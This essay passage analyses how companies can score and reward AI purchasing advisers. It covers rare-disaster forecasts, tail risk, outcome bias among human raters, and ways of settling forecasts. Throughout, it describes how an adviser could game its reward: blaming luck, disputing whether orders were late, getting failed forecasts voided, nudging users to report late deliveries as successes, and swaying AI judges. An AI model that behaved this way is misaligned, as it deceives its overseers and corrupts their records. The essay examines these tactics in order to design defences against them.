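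The log score penalizes the adviser's error more heavily, and the same calculation gives about 1,070 cases instead of 2,000, but a single event can decide the ranking. Each recommendation without a recall puts an adviser that states 0.1% ahead of one that states 1% by 0.009. A recall sets it back by 2.3, which cancels the lead from about 250 recommendations without one. If 0.1% is correct, there is still a 10% chance of a recall within 100 recommendations, which would leave the better forecaster with the worse score. A recall would also reverse the Brier ranking of these forecasts, but by only 0.018, which a few ordinary orders could outweigh.

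### Warning about everything

An adviser can protect itself by attaching a 2% chance of a recall to every recommendation, because it can then point to the warning after any recall. If the true chance is 0.1%, this adds 0.00036 to the expected Brier penalty per recommendation. Over 100 recommendations the total is 0.036, less than the 0.04 penalty for giving an 80% chance of on-time delivery to a single order that does arrive on time.

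A record of 100 orders was enough to expose an inflated forecast of port closures, but the 2% recall warning takes longer to disprove. Even if the true chance of a recall is 2% per order, there is a 13% chance of seeing none in 100 orders, and that chance falls to 5% only after about 150. An adviser that also warns of fires, frauds and embargoes, at 2% each, is easier to catch if the evaluator counts all the warnings together.

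It is quicker to compare the warning with the recommendation. If a recall costs $1 million, a 2% chance of one is an expected loss of $20,000. If an adviser forecasts that chance and still recommends the order to save $3,000, it has contradicted itself, and the manager can ask about it before ordering. If the true chance is 0.1%, the expected loss is $1,000 and the order makes sense.

### Small gains and a hidden risk of ruin

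An adviser can also earn good scores by choosing actions that usually turn out slightly better but occasionally ruin the user. Suppose a new supplier delivers on time 81% of the time and the old one 80%, but each order from the new one carries an extra 0.1% chance of a $5 million recall. An adviser paid for punctual deliveries and honest forecasts of them will recommend the new supplier. If punctuality is worth $2,000 an order, the switch gains an average of $20 per order in punctuality and costs an average of $5,000 in recalls. The adviser has forecast deliveries honestly, and there is a 90% chance that 100 orders pass without the extra recall.

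Fund managers can do this deliberately. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) describes an imaginary manager, Oz, who has $100 million of investors' money and no skill. Oz sells contracts for $100,000 each that pay the buyer $1 million if an event with a 10% chance, such as an unusually large rise in share prices, happens within the year. With the proceeds, Oz has enough money to back 111 contracts, and the fund is held in government bills paying 4%. In nine years out of ten, Oz owes nothing and the fund grows by 15.5%. If the event happens, the buyers collect $111 million and the investors are left with $4.5 million.

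Oz, a fund manager, has a 59% chance of getting through five years without a crash and can expect more than $19 million in fees over that time. Foster and Young prove that a manager with no ability can match any run of above-market returns with a probability of 1 divided by the factor by which those returns beat the market overall. Beating the market by 2% a year for ten years leaves a fund 22% ahead, so an unskilled manager can do it with probability 1/1.22, or 82%. Each year, the manager makes a fair bet that multiplies the fund by 1.02 with probability 1/1.02 and otherwise loses everything.

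Requiring Oz to forecast the crash would help only if Oz told the truth. Oz might state a 1% chance of a crash each year when the true chance was 10%. Five years without a crash would have a probability of 95% under the false figure and 59% under the true one, so they would be slight evidence for the false figure. A clean record can mean little for real funds too. According to *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), funds with impeccable records were among those that went bust in 2008 and 2009.

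Postponing bonuses or taking them back doesn't rule out such gaming either, as Foster and Young (2010) show in *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers*. Makarov and Plantin (2015), in *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*, are more hopeful about long-term contracts that move the manager's pay dates according to cumulative performance, but they find that hidden gambles are more likely when managers are impatient. A company might offer such a contract to the vendor of its AI adviser, but a vendor that expects to replace the model within months has much the same reason to be impatient.

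### Leaving out the size of the loss

"There is a 1% chance of a loss above $100,000" is a checkable forecast, but it can be exactly right even if the user goes bankrupt. A loss of $110,000 and a loss of $50 million count as the same miss.

A reader might multiply 1% by $100,000 and set aside $1,000. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, works out when this shortcut is safe. For *thin-tailed* quantities, where very large values are extremely rare, it is nearly right at high thresholds. For *fat-tailed* ones, the chance of a loss above x falls only as a power of x, roughly as 1/x^α, and the true expected loss is larger by a factor of

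> α / (α − 1)

The factor is 1.5 when α = 3 and 7.7 when α = 1.15, the value in one of Taleb's illustrations. In the second case, the reader should have set aside about $7,700.

The company could ask for more forecasts, such as the chance of losing over $1 million. But with α = 1.15, that chance is only 0.07%, and such losses make up 71% of the $7,700 expected cost. Most of that cost therefore comes from events that a record of ordinary length will not contain.

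Taleb concludes that a good record on yes-or-no forecasts need not lead to good results. He gives the example of a trader who thinks the market will probably rise but bets on a fall, because a fall would be much larger. The argument is weaker where the possible loss is limited, as when a company whose order of brackets is late can buy replacements elsewhere.

### Scoring the whole range of losses

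An adviser could instead state a probability for every possible size of loss, and proper scoring rules exist for such forecasts. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that this doesn't fully solve the problem. Whatever the true distribution of losses, if another distribution has a heavier tail, forecasts with that heavier tail can have expected scores arbitrarily close to the true distribution's. This holds for any proper scoring rule whose expected scores are finite.

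The proof uses a forecast that mixes the true distribution with a small share, say one part in a million, of a distribution with a much heavier tail. For ordinary losses, the forecast is practically the same as the truth. Far enough out, the heavier-tailed part accounts for nearly all the forecast's probability, so the forecast is completely wrong about extreme losses. But Brehmer and Strokorb show that the difference in expected score between the forecast and the truth shrinks to zero as the share of the heavier-tailed part does.

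Forecasts that are too optimistic can pass the check in the same way. If the chance of ruin is one in a million and the adviser states zero, the error raises its expected Brier penalty by one trillionth.

The theorem covers features of the extreme tail, including Taleb's α, which determines how much to set aside, but it does not cover every forecast of a large loss. With enough cases, a company can still score an adviser's forecast of the chance of losing more than $1 million, or of the amount that the adviser expects losses to exceed only 1% of the time. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which uses such scores to evaluate machine-learning models, lists the theorem and the large samples needed for rare events among its limitations.

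### Why judging only the disasters rewards alarmists

Because disasters matter most, a company may judge its advisers only on the cases where one happened, but this rewards pessimism, just as blaming an adviser only for late orders does. On the recalls alone, an alarmist that always says 50% has a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better), while an adviser that correctly gives every supplier a 1% chance of a recall has 0.98. On all the orders, the alarmist still scores 0.25, but the accurate adviser scores about 0.01.

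*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) compared two forecasters on 10,000 simulated results. One made the best possible use of the available information, and the other, an "extremist", added 2.5 to each of the first one's forecasts. Over all the results, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the good forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. On the highest 5% of results, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12. The paper found a similar reversal in real forecasts of US growth and inflation, where the model that did best over all quarters did poorly on the extreme ones. In those extreme quarters, all four models also seemed to predict inflation better a year ahead than for the current quarter.

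Judging forecasters by a single event can have serious consequences for them. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter for failing to warn the public. The Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. Serafini and colleagues chose 0.1% for their tests because it is comparable to an estimate of the chance, in the days before the earthquake, that a large one would strike in that area. A forecaster who honestly stated such a figure would look negligent to anyone who examined only that earthquake.

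A reviewer who sorts cases by outcome will get a biased result, even if they mean to be fair. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) discusses whether a shop's demand forecast was any good if its strawberries sold out by midday. Even calibrated forecasts will look too low on days picked because demand was extremely high.

Lerch and colleagues propose scoring every case. An evaluator can safely group cases by forecast, such as all orders with a stated recall risk above 1%, because the adviser fixed that group before anyone knew the results. Proper scores that give more weight to extreme results again ranked the extremist last, but they added little power to tell good forecasts from bad ones. When a record holds few or no extreme results, these weighted scores can give the better score to whichever forecaster gave disaster the lower probability.

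### Forecasting what comes before a disaster

The company can ask for forecasts of a *precursor*, a more common event that sometimes leads to the disaster. Suppose inspectors find faults in 5% of bracket deliveries, and the company estimates that one faulty delivery in 50 leads to a recall. The adviser forecasts the 5%, which the company can roughly check over 100 orders, and the company multiplies it by 1/50 to get a 0.1% risk of recall. This result is wrong if the 1/50 is wrong. If one faulty delivery in five actually leads to a recall, the risk is 1%, and checking the adviser's fault forecasts won't reveal the error, even if they are perfect.

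AI developers have a more refined version of this method for failures of the model itself. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each test prompt was to produce a harmful answer, even if the model never gave one. They took the ten highest probabilities, found the trend on a suitable scale and extended it to much larger numbers of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst case among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten.

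Their method assumes that the test prompts come from the same mix as the real ones, so its forecast can be badly wrong when the test set lacks some rare kind of prompt that users later send. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method to real users' toxic prompts, measuring the chance that a response would begin with an offensive word. The worst-case forecast was too low for all eleven models. To improve the forecasts, Schwarzer and Niekum trained models so that their common near-failures would better predict their rare failures. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings.

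For a one-off decision, such as moving all production to a new country, people may not have seen any precursor of a disaster often enough to know how it leads to one.

### Pooling copies and borrowing base rates

One company may need decades to collect 2,000 cases, but a vendor with 1,000 customers could collect 100,000 once each customer has made 100 decisions. The vendor would then expect 100 recalls if the true probability of a recall is 0.1%, and 1,000 if it is 1%. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that with over a billion users running agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure could happen many times.

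Pooling customers' records assumes that their decisions are similar, that they report their disasters, and that the disasters are mostly independent. Copies of one adviser may all recommend the same bracket maker, and one bad batch is then a single piece of evidence, however many customers it hits. Pooling also mainly helps later customers, because earlier customers have to suffer the disasters that supply the data.

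An outside base rate avoids some of that problem. If an insurer's records show that 1% of comparable suppliers cause a recall, an adviser that states 0.1% should have to explain why this supplier is ten times safer. This assumes that the comparison group is the right one, and Serafini and colleagues note that a credible reference model is hard to specify even in earthquake research. The adviser's own choices can also make the group misleading. The average crash rate of investment funds would understate the risk for Oz, who picked a strategy with a much higher crash rate.

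For a one-off decision, both methods depend on finding enough earlier decisions that resemble it. A company building its first factory abroad might use the failure rate of all first foreign factories, or only of those in the same industry and country, and the two rates could be quite different. Someone other than the adviser should choose which rate to use.

### Simulating disasters

Simulations can produce disasters without harming anyone. To save time, researchers use *importance sampling*, which makes failures more common in the simulation and gives each one proportionally less weight. If a simulation makes port fires 100 times as frequent, each fire counts as a hundredth of a fire. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used this method to estimate how often a model gives harmful answers. Its estimates from 1,000 samples per prompt mostly agreed with those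 from 10,000 ordinary samples.

The simulation has to include the ways disaster can happen. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* warns that if the altered simulation seldom visits an important route to failure, the few failures it finds there get enormous weights, which makes the estimate unstable. If it never visits that route, the estimate is too low. Asking the adviser to imagine its own worst behavior is no substitute for this simulation. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that a model would find such cases especially hard to sample or to judge with good calibration because they are rare.

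Researchers can rerun a language model as often as they like, but they need a model of the world for things they can't rerun, such as a supplier, a port or a financial market. That model's assumptions are hardest to check in a one-off decision, because there may be no past results to compare it with.

### Limiting the loss

The company can also limit how much it could lose on any recommendation, however likely the loss is. It can cap the size of an order, keep a second supplier, buy insurance or pay in stages. An investor who puts 2% of a portfolio into Oz's fund can lose at most 2% of the portfolio, whether the chance of a crash is 1% or 10%, and doesn't need to know which.

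The limit has to apply to the actual loss, not to an estimate of risk. Foster and Young say it is extremely difficult to design measures of exposure that a manager can't get around with complex financial contracts. Ordinary purchases can have hidden exposure too. A $500 box of brackets could cause an injury that costs the company millions, so a cap on the order's price wouldn't cap the loss. Fifty small orders, each within the limit, could all fail because of the same defect. Insurance limits the loss only if the policy covers the event and the insurer can pay.

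Limits also cost money every time, because a second supplier or a smaller order usually means a higher price. The company still has to do some forecasting, because it needs an idea of the risk to decide how much protection to buy. It also can't test a factory by building a twentieth of one, though it may be able to rent a factory for a year first.

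## Whether scoring forecasts removes the reward for blaming luck

An adviser gains nothing by blaming luck for a late order if the company bases the adviser's reward only on the recorded forecast and the settled result. If the reward also depends on someone's rating of the adviser, a good excuse helps the adviser as much as it did before the company scored forecasts.

### A reward that ignores the excuse

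The combined reward for success and an honest forecast was

> reward = wY − (q − Y)²

where Y is 1 for an on-time order and 0 for a late one, q is the forecast and w is the weight on success. Nothing in this formula depends on what the adviser says after the delivery. If w is 1 and the adviser gave the late brackets an 80% chance of being on time, it gets −0.64 whether it blames the storm, admits that it overlooked a delivery record or says nothing. Training on that order has no reason to favor one message over another.

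Scoring forecasts removes the reward for making excuses, but a model that already has the habit may keep it. Language models sometimes blame outside causes even when nobody rewards them for it. A model may also have picked up the habit in other work, if its vendor trained it on user ratings there.

An excuse can also increase the adviser's later rewards. An honest adviser expects a reward of 0.64 from an order with an 80% chance of success, and zero if the manager stops using the adviser. If blaming the storm raises the chance of getting the next such order by 10 percentage points, the excuse adds 0.064 to the adviser's expected reward. Training that adds up rewards over a series of orders could therefore teach the adviser to make excuses. The company can avoid this by training on each order separately, so that the reward for a message about one order doesn't include rewards from later orders.

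### What a rating adds

Suppose the company also asks the manager for a rating after each delivery. The reward becomes

> reward = wY − (q − Y)² + kH

where H is the number of stars and k is the value of a star. By the time the adviser explains a late order, it can no longer change Y or q. It can only change H, so the gain from an excuse is

> k × (stars with the excuse − stars without it)

The forecast does not appear in this expression. In the earlier example, a message about a closed port earned three stars and an admission of carelessness earned two. If each star is worth 0.1, the rewards for the late order are:

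| Message after the late order | Forecast and result | Rating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A storm closed the port" | −0.64 | 0.30 | −0.34 |
| "I overlooked the delivery record" | −0.64 | 0.20 | −0.44 |

The excuse adds 0.10 to the total, just as it would without a forecast. Multiplying the score by ten would lower both totals but leave the difference at 0.10, although the larger swings in the score might make this small difference harder to detect during training.

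A rating that depends only on the result does little harm. If the manager gives four stars for every on-time order and two for every late one, whatever the adviser says, success is worth an extra 0.2. This is the same as raising w from 1 to 1.2, so the adviser still does best by forecasting honestly. Ratings cause problems when the adviser can persuade the manager to raise them. If an excuse wins back one of the two lost stars, the extra value of success falls to 0.1, so the adviser has a reason to make the excuse and less reason to avoid a late order.

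The size of this problem therefore depends partly on how much people lower their rating of an adviser after a bad result. A manager who had seen the 80% forecast and took it seriously might not lower the adviser's rating at all, in which case the adviser would have little to gain from an excuse.

### Raters who know the odds

Baron and Hershey tested whether people judge decisions fairly when they know the odds. In their first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when the patient died. Across all the matched cases, the average rating was 0.70 points higher when the result was good.

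The researchers asked eight of the students whether the result should count, and seven said no. Those seven still gave higher ratings after good results, as did all four students who believed they had ignored the results.

In the medical cases, students might have suspected that the physician knew more than they did. Another experiment ruled this out by using gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel, where the person choosing couldn't have known more than the students. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated the decision to take a gamble about 10 points higher when it won than when it lost. They rated the decision to turn a gamble down 5 points higher when it would have lost than when it would have won.

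Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people instead of twenty students and found the same effect. Each participant saw only one outcome and had to state the 8% risk correctly before rating the decision. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient made the decision, the difference was 0.77. Most participants thought the outcome should count, but even among the 44 who said it should not, ratings differed by 0.64 standard deviations.

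*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of over 2,000 people, included a version of the same case. On average, people rated the decision 1.66 when the operation succeeded and 0.88 when it failed. The failed operation appears to have had the lower stated risk, 2% rather than 8%, so people may have given the safer decision the lower rating.

#### Paying for luck

Luck also affects how much real money people give others. In *Why Blame?*, Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini (2013) put students in pairs. One student, the agent, chose between a lottery and a guaranteed sum on behalf of the other, the payer. Everyone then watched a four-sided die being thrown to decide the lottery. The payer could divide up to $15 of the experimenters' money between the agent and a randomly chosen third person.

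After allowing for the payer's winnings and the quality of the choice, agents who had chosen the lottery received $4.42 less when it lost than when it won. Agents who had chosen the certain sum received $1.67 less when the lottery would have won than when it would have lost, even though the die did not affect what the payer got. Payers gave more to the third person when they gave less to the agent, so they were not simply in a bad mood with everyone. When payers had to use their own money, the differences shrank to $2.51 and $0.79.

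The payers did take some notice of the odds, giving the agent about 49 cents more for each dollar by which the chosen option was better on average. The largest such advantage in the experiment was $4.50, which earned an agent about $2.20, half as much as a lucky throw did.

Gurdal and colleagues suggest that this behavior comes from a rule that usually makes sense. An employer who can't see how hard an agent works has to pay more for good results, even if that sometimes punishes a hard-working agent for bad luck. People may follow the same rule when the agent's effort could not have mattered. A company can't see how carefully its adviser checked a supplier, so it has good reason to pay for results. But it can do this by choosing w, and then nobody can negotiate the amount down after a failure.

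#### Choosing who decides next

A company that trains its adviser on the score alone may still renew whichever adviser its staff prefer, in which case the staff's rating still matters. Baron and Hershey studied how people make such choices. They asked 111 students whether they would let another student pick gambles for them, and measured their willingness by offering or charging small sums. The other student chose twice between an ordinary deck of cards, half red and half black, and a "mystery deck" of unknown make-up. A red card won $20 for both of them.

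When the other student picked the mystery deck first and won both times, 13 participants became more willing to let that student decide and one became less willing. When the student lost both times, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. Yet the loser had chosen better, because drawing a black card from the mystery deck is a reason to switch to the ordinary one, as the loser did. The winner switched away from the mystery deck just after it had produced a red card.

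### What makes raters fairer

A recorded forecast could still help in part, because it should reduce hindsight bias even if it leaves much of the outcome bias.

*Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (Kneer and Skoczeń, 2022) reports ten experiments that measured both effects in 2,043 people. In the main story, a strawberry farmer houses her workers near a river and spends the year's money on new kitchens instead of flood protection. The story ends either with no flood or with a flood that kills a worker and two children. Readers judged how likely a flood had been, how negligent the farmer was, and how much blame and punishment she deserved.

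The researchers tried three ways of making these judgments fairer. The table shows how far the flood raised blame and punishment, in standard deviations.

| Help given to readers | Blame | Punishment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| They estimated the chance of a flood before learning the result | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| They read both endings, then learned which was true | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| An expert witness put the chance of a flood at 5% | 0.38 | 0.63 |

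The readers who saw both endings had their own comparison group, in which the effects were 0.94 and 1.22, so that method did better than the table suggests. With the expert's figure, the flood no longer significantly affected how likely readers thought it had been or how negligent they thought the farmer was. It still increased blame and punishment, but by about half as much as before. A second story, about a speeding driver, gave similar results, except that the expert's figure reduced the effect on punishment by less, from 1.45 to 1.12.

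Asking readers for their own estimate first helped least. Across the two stories combined, it did not significantly reduce the effect on blame. So a company that has managers write down their own probabilities before each order should not expect much fairer ratings afterwards.

The adviser's 80% is more like the expert's 5%, except that the expert had no stake in the case. More than half of the readers still put the chance of a flood above 5%. A manager has better reason to doubt a figure from the adviser whose work is under review. It would probably help to print the supplier's past on-time rate, from the company's own records, next to the forecast on the rating form. The form could also ask how the manager would have rated the same recommendation if the order had arrived on time.

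Stronger evidence about a decision can do more, at least for judgments of its quality. In *Can advisors eliminate the outcome bias in judgements and outcome-based emotions?*, Bachmann (2018) had people make investment decisions with or without advice, then randomly assigned them a gain, a loss or neither. The advice removed doubt about which choice was best, and this could eliminate outcome bias in people's judgments of the quality of their decisions, especially after losses. But advised people reacted more emotionally to bad results than unadvised people who thought equally well of their decisions, and after a loss they were less willing to make the same decision again.

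In that experiment, the best choice followed from minimal rules of rational behavior. A purchasing adviser can seldom prove that its choice was best, because an 80% forecast doesn't show that there was no better supplier. And a manager who accepts that the advice was good may still be upset about the late brackets and give the adviser a lower rating.

None of these experiments let the decision maker offer an excuse. Even when people knew the odds, a bad result still had much of its effect on how they judged the decision maker, so an excuse might recover some of the lost approval. The experiments don't show how much it would recover, or whether a recorded forecast would make people more skeptical of the excuse. The forecast might even make the excuse more convincing, since the adviser could add that it had warned of a 20% chance of delay.

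### Two advisers and one result

Ratings become even less reliable when several advisers contribute to a result that arrives much later. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 people played six rounds of a naval battle game. Each minute, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to use for defense and another recommended how many to use for attack. The player made the decision but did not learn the final score for up to seven minutes.

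The score depended mainly on when players sent aircraft to defend. But after a bad game, players who had been attacking early often switched to attacking late and left their defense unchanged. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players had trouble working out which adviser's recommendations to adjust.

That conclusion is based on the players' moves. The researchers also asked players how much they trusted each adviser but did not analyze the answers, and they identified the best strategy from the scores in these games. Half of the players saw a confidence figure with each recommendation, but the researchers analyzed all the players together. The figure was also based on the program's probability of choosing that action, which is not a forecast of success. The experiment therefore can't show whether advance forecasts would help.

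A company with two advisers can avoid the problem by having each forecast a separate event. If one adviser chooses the supplier and the other books the carrier, the first can forecast whether the goods will leave the factory by 8 March, and the second whether they will arrive within six days of leaving. If the goods are late, the scores show which stage went wrong. A single rating for the whole order would give each adviser a reason to blame the other.

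AI advisers could also blame the manager, who may be too ready to agree. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports four studies, with 1,801 people in total, about mistakes for which two teammates were jointly responsible and there was no good reason to blame one more than the other. People held a human more responsible when the teammate was an AI than when it was another human, even when they imagined themselves as the human in the team. An adviser might therefore avoid blame more easily by saying that the manager approved the order than by citing bad luck, such as a storm.

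### Where framing moves once the score is fixed

Even with the rating removed from the reward, the adviser has an incentive to influence how people describe a result. It can gain by influencing the facts that go into the formula, and these gains can be much larger than a star in the rating. The table shows the rewards for a late order with a forecast of 80% when w is 1.

| What the adviser obtains | Reward before | Reward after | Gain |
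|---|---|---|---|
| One more star, where ratings count | −0.44 | −0.34 | 0.10 |
| The company voids the forecast | −0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| The company settles the order as on time | −0.64 | 0.96 | 1.60 |

Reversing a settlement is worth as much as a real success, so the gain is largest after a confident forecast fails. If the company raises w to 2 to encourage effort, the gain in this example rises to 2.60.

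If the company lets the adviser choose which event to forecast, the adviser can frame the outcome in its favor before the order is placed. Forecasting that the supplier will dispatch the brackets on time, which has a 95% chance, earns an expected reward of 0.90, compared with 0.64 for forecasting delivery. The adviser could also prepare an excuse by stating a needlessly low probability, but the score does penalize that.

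An adviser can gain by disputing whether an order counts as late. Suppose 4,990 of the 5,000 brackets arrive by the deadline and the adviser argues that the order was "substantially complete". If such arguments succeed for one late order in ten, each is worth 0.16 on average, more than the extra star. They also give an adviser whose orders actually arrive on time 80% of the time a reason to state 82%. The company will record 82% of the adviser's orders as on time, so that forecast gets the best expected score and will look perfectly calibrated.

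A program that settles disputes can also be swayed, even when it has the evidence. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes an AI judge that could inspect a database to check whether another agent had moved 200 rows. The judge confirmed that all 200 had moved and scored the work 0.99. When it also received a false note from an earlier "expert" check, it still confirmed the 200 rows but lowered the score to 0.70 and failed the work. The note was an unfair accusation, but an unfair excuse might sway a judge in the same way.

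An AI judge's stated reasons may not reveal what influenced its verdict. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that AI judges favored answers with labels such as "expert" or "recent" but rarely mentioned the labels in their explanations. With GPT-4o, changing which answer was labeled "expert" and which "unknown" produced a verdict shift of 18%. A program that settles forecasts should therefore receive the forecast, the rule and the warehouse log, but none of the adviser's messages.

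**Requests to void a case.** After a late delivery, the adviser may point out that the company changed the delivery address and ask it to void the forecast. If the company agrees to this for a share v of late orders and never voids an on-time one, the adviser's best forecast is no longer the true chance p but

> p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − v))

If p is 80% and v is one half, ten of every 100 orders are dropped from the scoring and the best forecast is 89%, the same as when the company left out cancelled orders.

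The company can prevent this by having someone who doesn't know the result decide whether to void a forecast. If a changed address voids late and on-time orders alike, 80% is again the best forecast. The evaluator can also check the voided orders. If they were voided for reasons unrelated to lateness, about eight in ten should have arrived on time, and the chance that all ten were late would be about one in ten million.

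A shopper or small business may have no warehouse log, so the company that runs the adviser has to ask whether the order came on time. Before the user answers, the adviser might write, "Your parts arrived close to schedule. Shall I mark this as a success?" Some users will say yes even if the delivery was late. Others may not bother to report a late delivery after reading a sympathetic message about the storm. If half of the late orders go unreported, this affects the forecasts in the same way as the example of voided orders.

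It is safer for a separate system to ask users for the date on the delivery note, using fixed wording, before the adviser contacts them. The company can phone a random sample of those who don't answer. If late deliveries are more common among them than among users who reply, the record is too favorable.

### Hearing explanations without paying for them

A company could stop an adviser from blaming bad luck by ignoring everything it reports after a failure, but the company would lose useful information. The report may show that the customs form lacked a page or that the port closes every March, which the manager needs to know before placing the next order. Someone waiting for a shipment of brackets also needs to know whether it is two days away or lost at sea.

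An adviser's explanations can also correct errors in how forecasts were settled. Suppose 80 of 100 orders arrive on time, but the log wrongly lists four of them as late and one late order as on time. The log then shows 77 on-time deliveries. If the adviser points out the four missing successes and the carrier's signed delivery notes confirm them, the corrected count is 81, which is closer to the truth. The adviser had no reason to mention the late order logged as on time, but the company can look for such errors by checking a random sample of the orders logged as on time.

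#### Settle first, then listen

The company can let explanations in without letting them set the reward if it does things in this order:

1. The stock controller settles the forecast from the log, and the system calculates the score.
2. The adviser explains what happened, and the manager uses the explanation to decide what to do next.
3. If the adviser says that the settlement is wrong, it names a document that it did not write, such as a signed delivery note. Someone who has not read the explanation checks that document against the rule.
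4. The company changes the score only if the document shows that the recorded result was wrong.

A true statement about a storm doesn't change the adviser's score, because the order was still late. The score does change if a signed note shows that the brackets arrived on 13 March, however well or badly the adviser presents it.

An adviser might still challenge every late order in the hope that the checker makes a mistake. The company can deter this by deducting a small fee from the reward for each failed challenge. Suppose a false challenge succeeds 5% of the time and a true one 90%. With 1.60 at stake and a fee of 0.20, a false challenge loses 0.11 on average and a true one gains 1.42. The fee has to rise if the checker makes more mistakes or if w is larger.

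#### Ratings that leave out the result

Some companies will still want human ratings because the score doesn't cover everything they care about. An adviser can forecast deliveries well and still ignore instructions, explain its advice badly or overlook a safety risk. Baron and Hershey suggest that after a bad outcome, it can help to reanalyze the decision from the decision maker's viewpoint at the time. A company can do this for a sample of all its orders, including the successful ones. The reviewer receives the recommendation, the forecast and the documents the adviser had read, but isn't told whether the order was late.

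The reward still contains kH, but H now depends only on a file that the company closed before the result, so an excuse can't raise it and outcome bias or hindsight bias can't lower it. The reviewer may still reward confident or attractive writing, as customers did when they rated the shopping chatbot immediately. The forecast score partly offsets this, because an adviser that overstates a probability to impress the reviewer loses points once the results are known. A reviewer who checks the documents is also harder to impress than a customer who can't see them.

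#### Lessons the adviser writes for itself

Many AI agents write notes after a task and read them before the next one, so an adviser's explanation can influence its later decisions even if nobody rewards the explanation. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) tested this in 256 artificial settings, each with two tools of known reliability. An earlier run had used one tool and succeeded or failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that run, and a fresh session of the same model read the lesson and chose a tool.

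When the more reliable tool had failed by chance, the lesson and the failure report together led to the worse tool being chosen in some sessions. When the same lesson appeared next to a report of success, the worse tool was chosen only 0.2% of the time. Adding three sentences about decision quality to the instructions for writing the lesson lowered the rate of choosing the worse tool after a chance failure to 7.5%.

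A purchasing adviser could make the same mistake by dropping a good supplier after a storm delays one order. Its notes should therefore include the explanation, the original forecast and the supplier's full delivery record. If the notes say "Late because of a storm; 80% forecast; 46 of the last 50 orders on time", the adviser has less reason to switch suppliers in the next session than if they say "this supplier was late".
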